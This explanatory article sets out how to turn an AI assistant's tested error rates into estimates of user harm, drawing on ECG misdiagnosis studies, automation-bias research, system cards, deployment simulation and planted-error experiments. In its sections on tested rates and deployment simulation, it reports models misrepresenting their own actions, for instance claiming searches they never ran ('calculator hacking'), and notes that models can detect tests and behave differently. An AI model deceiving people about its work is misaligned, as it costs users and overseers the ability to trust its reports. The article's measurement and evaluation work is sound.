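# From Tested Error Rates to User Harm: How to Estimate What an AI Assistant's Mistakes Cost

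## How a wrong answer becomes a harm

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft documents and give advice on anything from recipes to medication, and some of what they write is wrong. Testers ask an assistant a chosen set of questions, judge the answers, and report the share that were wrong, which is called the tested error rate. It is often the only figure available to someone comparing two assistants, but it doesn't measure how dangerous their mistakes are.

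A wrong answer causes harm only when someone misses the mistake and acts on it, and the loss may be ten minutes or a life's savings. So if testers find one assistant wrong twice as often as another, its users don't necessarily suffer twice the harm. They would if both assistants' users were equally likely to miss a mistake and act on it, and lost the same amount on average when they did.

Heart recordings from southern Sweden show how many patients reached each step. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity, and most modern machines print a computer's diagnosis with the trace. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covers 988 patients for whom the software had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders, which doctors often treat with blood thinners. Experts reread every ECG and found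 the diagnosis wrong in 89 cases, or 9%. In 77 of those cases, the patient's file included the primary care doctor's own reading. The doctor had corrected the software in 41 of them and accepted its mistake in 36. Twelve patients started on blood thinners because of a wrong diagnosis. None of their files recorded a major bleed, the main danger of those drugs.

Of the 89 errors, 36 went unnoticed and 12 led to wrong treatment. No injury was recorded, but that was partly luck. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on these drugs, so 12 patients treated for a full year would have an average of 0.35 to 0.52 major bleeds between them. It is unsurprising that none was recorded, but the patients were still put at risk for no benefit. An estimate of harm therefore uses expected harm, the average over many such groups of patients, rather than the number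 of injuries in one group.

### The formula

For one kind of error, the steps multiply:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate in use × (1 − noticing rate) × chance of acting × severity

- The number of uses, or exposure, counts the occasions on which an error could have done harm. An incident is a reported event in which someone links an AI system's behaviour to harm or near harm, and a pile of incident reports gives no rate until someone divides it by exposure.
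- The error rate in use is the share of answers that are wrong on the questions real users ask, in the product they actually use. It may be higher or lower than the tested rate.
- The noticing rate is the share of the assistant's errors that the user recognises as errors before acting on them. The rest are unnoticed errors. Researchers can measure this with planted errors, mistakes that they insert on purpose to see whether people catch them.
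- The chance of acting is the share of unnoticed errors that lead the user to do something. Plenty of answers satisfy a passing curiosity and go no further.
- Severity is how bad the result is when someone acts on the error, in whatever unit suits the case: money, days of illness, a benefit wrongly refused.

Total harm is summed over all kinds of error because some do far more harm than others. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of small and mid-sized language models whose weights anyone can download, criticizes error counts for treating a wrong publication date and an invented court opinion as equal. It borrows an equation from earthquake research, log₁₀ N = a − bm, where N is the number of errors of magnitude m or greater. The slope b measures how quickly N falls as severity rises. If b is 1, each one-point increase in m reduces N to a tenth; if b is 0.5, to about a third.

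*ERRORQUAKE* reports a correlation of −0.86 between model size and slope across 11 models, using human-checked scores. Larger models tended to have a higher proportion of severe errors. The correlation was weaker (−0.56) with scores from automated judges. The sample is small and includes no proprietary frontier systems, so the pattern may not hold for the assistants most people use. If it does, a larger model could make fewer mistakes than a smaller one and still cause more harm.

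### Two assistants

An assistant with a lower tested error rate can still produce more errors that users don't notice. In an invented example, assistant A errs in 10% of its answers and its users notice 90% of the errors, while assistant B errs in 4% and its users notice 60%. Unnoticed errors therefore occur in 1% of A's answers and 1.6% of B's.

| Per 1,000 answers | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
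| Wrong | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong, and the user notices | 90 | 24 |
| Wrong, and the user does not notice | 10 | 16 |

B does much better on the test but leaves more errors unnoticed, in 1.6% of answers compared with 1.0% for A. B's users would have to notice 75% of its errors to match A's rate. Such a gap might arise if a developer removes the blatant mistakes first, leaving ones that are harder to spot, or if people who seldom catch an assistant's mistakes stop checking. Experiments on how often users notice errors are needed to test whether either happens in practice.

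Severity can change the ranking again, and averages are misleading here. If 90 of A's 100 errors would each cost a user $1 and the other 10 would each cost $100, the average error would cost $10.90, and multiplying that by the 10 unnoticed errors gives $109. But if users catch all the $1 errors and miss all the $100 ones, the real cost is $1,000, about nine times as much. Users notice 90% of the errors in both calculations. Multiplying the averages is accurate only if people are equally good at spotting trivial and serious mistakes.

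Real data rarely allow so clean a comparison, but a second ECG study comes close. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) covers 1,085 patients whom hospital software had labelled with atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on at least one recording for 382 of them, or 35%, roughly four times the Swedish share. The ordering doctors failed to correct it for only 24% of those patients, compared with 47% in Sweden. Uncorrected errors therefore affected about 8.5% of all patients with a computer diagnosis in the hospital and 4.2% in Sweden, so a fourfold difference in errors became a twofold difference in uncorrected errors. The ratio is rough because Bogun and colleagues had about two recordings per patient, which gave the software more chances to be wrong about each person, while Lindow and colleagues counted one.

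Engineers have long kept these quantities separate. US military procedures described failure mode and effects analysis as early as 1949, and the method later spread to spaceflight, car making and hospitals. A team lists everything that could go wrong in a process and scores each item separately for how likely it is to happen, how likely it is to escape detection, and how severe it would be. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017), each score runs from 1 to 10, and the team multiplies each item's three scores, then adds up the products for the whole process.

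In the toolkit's worked example, on dispensing medicines in a hospital, two failures each have scores that multiply to 250. Patients may receive a drug that a doctor has already discontinued, which scores 10 for likelihood, 5 for escaping detection and 5 for severity. Staff may divert narcotics, which scores 5, 5 and 10. The first failure is less severe but more frequent, so a count of failures alone would rank it far above the second. This method is cruder than the formula above. A score of 10 need not mean twice the probability of a 5, so the products can rank problems by priority but don't measure the amount of harm. The method also has no separate score for whether anyone acts on the failure.

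### Harm caused and harm prevented

Whether people are better or worse off using an assistant depends on the baseline, which is how well the same people would do without it, using a search engine, for example, or their own knowledge. If a search engine would have left them with 30 unnoticed errors on the same 1,000 questions, both A, with 10, and B, with 16, are an improvement. The quantity to estimate is therefore the harm people suffer with the assistant minus the harm they would have suffered without it, which can be negative.

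The baseline matters even for answers that are plainly wrong. Lindow and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which Tsai and colleagues had hospital residents read ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. When the computer was wrong, residents who saw its interpretation read 48% of the ECGs correctly, compared with 57% for residents who didn't see it. The computer's mistakes therefore lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, and the other 43 points of the 52% error rate would have been there anyway. When the computer was right, its interpretation raised accuracy from 53% to 68%.

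One way to isolate the harm an assistant causes is to record what people think before they see its advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. It counts the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. This strict measure excludes people who were already wrong and stayed wrong. It suits doctors who have already formed an opinion better than members of the public who ask an assistant because they don't know the answer.

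AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by researchers who test people and AI systems together, warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures. In their study of nurses and nursing students judging intensive-care cases, participants did 53% to 67% better than they did unaided when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading, with the gains and losses falling on different patients.

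### Where the study of automation bias began

Research on how people handle a machine's mistakes is much older than chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces it from aviation to computer aids for doctors. The central idea is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength and duration of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must account for their decisions.

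The aviation researchers distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence in front of them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment on both. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge drifting into the red. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could fail but the gauges never would.

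Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no alert, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the monitor gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions even though the gauges contradicted them. Overall, though, students with the monitor did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

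On the 88 events where the monitor worked, it added about 11 correct responses, and on the 12 where it failed, it led to about 6 fewer. Each failure therefore did about four times as much harm as each correct prompt did good, but the monitor still helped overall because it rarely failed. If it had failed on more than about 20% of events and the students had behaved the same way, they would have done better without it. By the same calculation, Tsai's residents would have done better without their computer only if it had been wrong more than about 60% of the time. The thresholds differ because the students could do nearly everything unaided and had a lot to lose, whereas the residents misread almost half the ECGs on their own. Both calculations treat all mistakes as equally harmful, which isn't true of real mistakes.

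A follow-up experiment in Skitka's report tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member didn't change either kind of error, nor did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching people about the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for ordinary training, but didn't change omission errors.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting it. They observed that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Researchers now mostly speak of overreliance, following the assistant when it is wrong, and underreliance, rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling. A user may distrust an assistant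 and follow it anyway to save time. The formula for harm leaves out underreliance, but a full estimate should include it, because a patient who dismisses correct advice to see a doctor loses the benefit of that advice. A warning that makes users suspicious of every answer may reduce losses from overreliance but increase losses from underreliance.

### Two opposed expectations

One view is that tested error rates overstate harm because users filter out bad answers. They know something about their own affairs, find some answers implausible, and ask someone else about anything important. The ECG records support this view. Doctors corrected about half the software's errors in Sweden and three-quarters in the hospital that Bogun and colleagues studied. In nine of the Swedish cases, the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. But these were trained people checking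 a familiar kind of output, and a layperson with a question about drug interactions has much less to check the answer against.

The second view is that the rates understate harm, because a language model's errors read like its correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models present invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. In 2023 *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicted that automation bias would lead doctors who used them into errors of commission. The prediction is reasonable, but it rests largely on evidence from older kinds of software. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes the bias worse, but reports that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

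If 4% of answers are wrong, users cannot miss more than 4%, so the second view, taken literally, can't be right about wrong answers alone. It is right that people may discount a low error rate further because they assume users will catch most of the remaining errors, when users may catch very few. Many tests also miss omissions. Skitka's students missed events about which the monitor had displayed nothing, and a tester who marks only the statements in an answer will not count a missing warning as an error. Much of the disagreement is about the noticing rate and whether it falls as assistants improve.

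## Reading a tested error rate and estimating the rate in actual use

The same model can have very different error rates on different tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document from OpenAI, reports several for a model named gpt-5-thinking. Without web access, the model answered 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, incorrectly. With web access, about 1% of its claims or fewer were wrong on three public test sets that ask for long factual answers. Its error rate was 4.5% on questions like those ChatGPT users really ask. These figures may all be accurate. To estimate the error rate in actual use, readers have to decide which figure comes closest to the questions and product they care about, and how far to adjust it.

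### Per claim or per answer

One answer can contain many factual claims, so testers can measure errors per claim or per answer. OpenAI does both. Its rate per claim is the share of claims with any factual error, minor or major, and its rate per answer is the share of answers with at least one major error. The table gives both rates for four models on questions representative of ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on.

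| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Going from o3 to gpt-5-thinking cut the share of claims that were wrong by 65% and the share of answers with a major mistake by 78%. For gpt-5-thinking, these rates were 4.5% and 4.8%, which are close only by coincidence. The model made 7.2 correct claims per answer, so a 4.5% error rate means about 0.34 wrong claims per answer. If each wrong claim had been in a different answer, 34% of answers would have contained a mistake. Only 4.8% contained a major one, so most of the mistakes were either minor or bunched together in a few answers. The share of answers with any mistake, major or minor, could therefore be anywhere from 4.8% to 34%.

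OpenAI used the same two measures for GPT-5.2 four months later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows the results in charts, and Aigazine, a news site, gives the values as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers. A reader who mistook the first figure for a rate per answer would expect one bad answer in 125, but the second implies about one in 17. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI explains that the rates differ because most responses contain many claims.

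Aigazine also gives figures of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers for GPT-5 Thinking, taken from the same charts. In August, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. A change in the model alone is unlikely to have cut the rate per claim by three-quarters while raising the rate per answer by half. OpenAI probably changed the questions, the grading or the way it divided answers into claims. Dividing answers into more claims, for instance, lowers the rate per claim without correcting any mistakes. It is therefore much safer to compare models within one system card than across cards.

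Longer answers can also offset much of an improvement in accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each answer.

The error rate per answer is usually a better starting point for estimating harm than the rate per claim. The formula for expected harm is based on the number of uses, and users who act on the assistant's output generally act on a whole answer. The rate per claim is more suitable for someone who wants one fact and ignores the rest of the answer.

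### Who marked the answers

OpenAI's factuality rates come from another language model, which checks claims against the web. To validate this grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed.

That is reassuring about the direction of the grader's mistakes but doesn't help much with their size. If the grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims wrong, and people marked no more than that, the two could disagree on at most 9% of claims. They disagreed on 25% of the validation sample, so its claims were probably wrong or doubtful much more often than usual. That means nobody can use the 75% agreement rate to work out how far off the 4.5% is.

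What an estimator needs is two separate numbers: how many errors the grader catches, and how many correct claims it wrongly flags.

reported rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × share of correct claims flagged

If 4% of claims are wrong, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the correct ones, the reported error rate will be 6.48%, and 44% of the flagged claims will be correct. When errors are rare, false alarms cause most of the distortion because there are so many correct claims to flag. Testers can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate (the share of correct claims flagged) from the reported rate, then dividing by the share of errors caught minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (6.48 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 4%. Testers can get both numbers by having people check a random sample of the claims the grader passed as well as the ones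 it flagged.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from false alarms, in which the test counted requested translations of hateful text as failures even though OpenAI's policies allow them.

Marking is much more reliable when the right answer is a letter or a number. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) had people review 1,280 items from mostly multiple-choice and numeric tests, and the reviewers agreed with the automatic marking on 98.7% of them. But people seldom bring an assistant the questions that are easiest to mark.

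### How the testers chose the questions

Developers often test on questions that earlier models got wrong, because easy ones no longer show which model is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test set of this kind, built from difficult real conversations to check whether a model produces content that OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the release's three models, failed on 5.2% of the sexual-content prompts. For an ordinary sample of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that the model would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of replies, so the rate on the hard set is about 70 times as high. OpenAI warns that error rates on such sets do not represent average traffic.

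No fixed factor converts a tested error rate into the rate in actual use. In its tests of gender bias, OpenAI deliberately used prompts about ten times as hard as normal traffic and divided the result by ten. Its figures on deception suggest how rough such a shortcut can be. Deception here means misrepresenting the model's own reasoning or actions, for instance by claiming to have run a search that it never ran. GPT-5.1 did this in 7.7% of real traffic and 11.8% of a hard test set, a ratio of 1.5. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 1.6% and 5.4%, a ratio of 3.4. In another test, which removed the images from questions about images and demanded a strictly formatted answer, the deception rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2, while deception in real traffic fell by four-fifths.

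OpenAI describes conversations that users have flagged as especially prone to errors and unrepresentative of traffic. Someone also noticed a mistake in each one, so a test built on them reveals little about the unnoticed errors that do the harm. GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly less likely than GPT-5.5 to repeat the specific errors users had flagged, but it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. Developers may be removing the conspicuous mistakes first. The difference could also be due to chance, because users flag a conversation after a model makes a particular error, and a second model is unlikely to make exactly the same one.

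A test predicts the error rate in actual use better when its questions resemble the ones users ask. For the original GPT-5 release, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, on conversations resembling real traffic. The faster GPT-5 model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

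When only a hard test is available, an estimator can reweight its results by multiplying the error rate on each type of question by that type's share of users' questions, then adding the products. If an assistant errs on 20% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones, a test with 80% hard questions gives an error rate of 16.4%. If only 5% of users' questions are hard, the rate in use is 2.9%. This method works only if the testers publish results by type and someone knows what users ask. A law firm's staff may ask hard questions all day, in which case the average error rate across all ChatGPT users would be far too low an estimate for them.

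### Repeated tries and the product people use

Most tests ask each question once, but an assistant that gets a question right may get it wrong the next time. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question five times through their chat websites. On average, two tries at the same question produced one right answer and one wrong answer 5.2% of the time.

The single-try rate is still the right one for estimating expected harm, because most people ask once. Consistency affects who suffers the errors and whether they can detect them. Suppose two assistants are each wrong 4% of the time. One always fails on the same 4% of questions, so everyone who asks one of those is misled, and asking again won't help. The other has a 4% chance of failing on any question, so a user who gets a wrong answer and asks again will usually get a right one that contradicts it, and may notice the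 conflict. But someone who asks the second assistant 50 different questions has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

Testers also tend to question the model through the programming interface (API) that software developers use, while most people use a chat website or app. The chat product adds hidden instructions, safety filters and other layers. Wang and colleagues measured the difference by sending identical prompts to the API and chat versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. They used a new browser session for every try, turned memory off, and disabled web search or told the model not to use it.

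Accuracy was higher through the API than on the website for all seven systems tested, by an average of 3.4 percentage points over nine benchmarks. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for one Gemini setting to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. For a system with a 4% error rate, an extra 3.4 points would nearly double the errors. The order of the systems also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

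Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behavior through the API. They added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions, which cut the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings did not significantly change accuracy, and a larger reasoning budget mattered in only one of the cases they tried. So outsiders can't yet correct an API score by matching the settings. Part of the gap may also come from companies running different versions of a model under the same name, which Wang and colleagues could not check.

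An error rate measured without web search also may not apply to a product that searches by default. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and the matching API model 401 questions on bias and safety, three times each with search on and off. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. The three runs did not all give the same answer on up to 21% of the questions. These multiple-choice questions test judgement and leave little to look up, so search might well help on factual ones.

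Test settings can also make the tested error rate lower than the rate in actual use. For the factuality results in its GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI ran the model at maximum reasoning effort with a search tool. People who use a quicker setting may see more errors.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, involved all of these problems. In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that it had "under-triaged" 51.6% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. The figure drew wide press coverage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, replied that much of the measured under-triage came from the way the test worked.

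Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the assistant written descriptions of patients and made it choose a letter, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to use only the information in the message, could not ask questions, and had to state its confidence. In the first study of their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared this exam format with ordinary patient-style messages, using five general-purpose models. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with patient-style messages, a difference they give as 6.4 points. On one asthma case, three of the models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it in every run when they could write freely.

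This was only a partial replication. Language models had written its 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and the comparison changed the hidden instructions along with the answer format. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a second study on the 60 original descriptions, the advantage reversed. Six models scored 81.8% in the original exam format and 78.7% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. They scored highest, at 84.4%, when they had to answer patient-style messages with a letter. The researchers have withdrawn their earlier suggestion that natural conversation improves the models' performance.

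Their stronger point is that the 51.6% mostly reflects one condition, asthma. Only four of the 60 descriptions were unambiguous emergencies: an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis called ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements such as lab results. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each description in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender. Of the 64 answers about emergencies, 33 (51.6%) were too hesitant to send the patient to hospital, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma.

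On the same four descriptions, the six general-purpose models under-triaged 17% of the time in the exam format, 50% in free text, and 21% with patient-style messages and a required letter answer. Every free-text "failure" was advice to see a doctor within a day or two. For the ketoacidosis case without lab results, the typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The graders, which were also language models, had to reduce this to one letter and often chose C, which meant seeing a doctor within a day or two. A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, a sample weighted towards hard cases, rated 20 of them safe. On the most contested answers, the physician often disagreed with the benchmark's answer key.

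ChatGPT Health may still handle emergencies badly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because it wasn't available in Australia, and in the original data it answered C in 15 of 16 versions of the asthma case without measurements. Their test formats also led the models to reply differently, so the researchers can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the marking. But it would be a mistake to use 51.6% in a harm calculation as the share of real emergencies that the assistant gets wrong. Real patients bring many other emergencies, and they can answer when the assistant asks for a blood sugar reading.

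### Deployment simulation

A developer can avoid much of this by testing a new model on real conversations before release. OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to some user message and discard everything after it.
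2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every known kind of misbehavior, then count how often each occurs. That is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. The method also deals with this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional test sets.

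Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates. For earlier releases, they worked out in retrospect what the method would have predicted. In 13 cases across the releases, a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more and OpenAI's usual hard prompts also gave a prediction. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of these cases, while the hard prompts were right in 7, which is close to chance.

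OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures the error in a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. The median error across several releases was 1.5, so a typical forecast for something that happens 10 times in 100,000 messages would be 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

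On average, the simulation was no more accurate than a simpler forecast that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation gave the better estimate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its advantage was in the categories that changed most, where it was closer in 8 of 11. For someone without access to the new model's conversations, the last measured rate is a reasonable first guess.

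Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the live product. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5, due to changes in what people ask. They tested the method only within the GPT-5 series. A new feature that drew people into new uses could change the questions much more.

OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-5.5's conversations. The system card gives a median error of 1.5 for misaligned behavior, such as misreporting what work the model has done, and 1.2 for forbidden content. These figures measure how faithful the replay is, because OpenAI obtained them by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with that model's real rates. They are not forecast errors, since a forecast for a new model is also affected by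 new questions from users. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but acknowledges that it could not check them fairly because it had since changed its simulation too much. It says it will prioritize such checks in future system cards.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. That is a weak signal, but it gives outsiders a rough check on a developer's figures.

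So far OpenAI has reported these forecasts only for misbehavior, not for everyday factual mistakes, although it says the method could measure any property of a model's replies. Factual mistakes should be easier to estimate because they are much more common. If about 5% of answers contain a major error, a random sample of 1,800 answers is enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point, provided the grading is sound.

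### When testers find no failures

Measuring rare failures takes far larger samples. If testers check 1,000 answers and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. This limit comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ when the true rate is p. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

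Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. If a sample of 100,000 has no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003%, which is about the threshold Williams and colleagues set for detecting a new kind of misbehavior. According to Wang and colleagues, people send ChatGPT billions of prompts every day. At one billion prompts, a rate of 0.003% would mean 30,000 failures a day. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

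The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. In the first study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the models recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency in all 75 exam-format trials. The rule would put the failure rate below 4%, but all 75 trials used versions of one scenario with obvious symptoms, so that limit may not hold for milder or less typical cases. The limit is also higher if the grader misses some failures. If it catches only half of them, 3/n becomes 6/n.

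Testers can detect rarer failures by sampling the conversations where those failures are most likely and then correcting for that choice, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a next step. For example, a dangerous mistake might be possible only in conversations about medication, which make up 1% of traffic. If testers check 3,000 of those conversations and find no such mistake, they can put its rate below 0.1% in medication conversations and below 0.001% in all traffic. A random sample of all traffic would need 300,000 conversations without the mistake to support the same claim.

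## Measuring whether users notice errors

A realistic error rate gives the number of wrong answers that reach people, but not how many of those errors people notice. Records of real conversations are only limited help, because a user who misses an error has no reason to mention it. So researchers usually plant errors in some of an assistant's answers, leave others correct, and record which answers people accept. They have tested students, doctors, caseworkers and members of the public this way, and the results depend a good deal on the design of the test.

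### Planting the errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people from two universities do three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions specifying which mistakes to make.

- Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot recommended a wrong order and gave reasons for it.
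- They summarised a 700-word article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 altered details. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, and the summary said cells.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's recommendations included 20 falsehoods, such as wrong admission prices and places that aren't in the city.

A planted error has to be plausible, or the experiment only measures whether people notice nonsense. Liu and colleagues ran pilot tests to check that their errors seemed natural. They also instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors if participants questioned it. A real assistant may correct itself when challenged, so participants who asked follow-up questions were less likely to find the errors than they would be in ordinary use.

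For the summary and the trip, the researchers scored each person by the share of planted errors left in the finished work. This share is easy to count, but it isn't quite a measure of noticing. A participant might delete a sentence to save space and remove its error without noticing it, or never ask about museums and so never see the wrong price. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and warned them that careless work might reduce their pay. This may have made participants use the chatbot more, or check it more, than they would at home.

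A bigger limitation is that no participant used a version of the chatbot without planted errors, so the scores don't separate people who were good at spotting mistakes from people who distrusted everything the chatbot wrote.

### Why some answers must be correct

Suppose two groups of users each reject 60% of an assistant's wrong answers. The first group also rejects 40% of the correct answers, while the second rejects only 5%. Both groups would get the same score in an experiment that used only wrong answers, even though the second is far better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

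Signal detection theory separates a user's skill at spotting errors from a general tendency to accept or doubt answers. It assumes that every answer seems wrong to the user to some degree, that wrong answers seem more wrong on average, and that the user rejects any answer that seems wrong enough to pass a threshold. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the user rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the user rejects.

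If the impressions from correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, these two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

leaning: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. It is 0 if the user rejects correct and wrong answers equally often. The user leans towards accepting answers if c is positive and towards doubting them if c is negative. The first group above has a sensitivity of 0.51 and leans neither way. The second has a sensitivity of 1.90 and leans towards accepting, with a c of 0.70.

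The distinction matters most for judging remedies. Suppose users reject 40% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and after a developer adds a warning they reject 60% and 22%. Sensitivity is 1.03 both before and after, so the warning has only made users more suspicious, although an experiment that tested only wrong answers would record a large improvement. Among 1,000 answers of which 5% are wrong, users would catch 10 more errors and reject 114 more correct answers. The warning is worthwhile only if missing an error does more than 11 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. If half the answers were wrong, as in many experiments, the same warning would lead users to catch 100 more errors and reject only 60 more correct answers.

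### Acceptance rates for a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Few studies of chatbots report both rates, but Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) gives enough data to calculate them. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. On each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the correct answer or the tempting one, with equal confidence. About half its answers were wrong. The table covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The last two columns are calculated from the rejection rates and are rough because they combine results from people of very different ability.

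| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, in a laboratory | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
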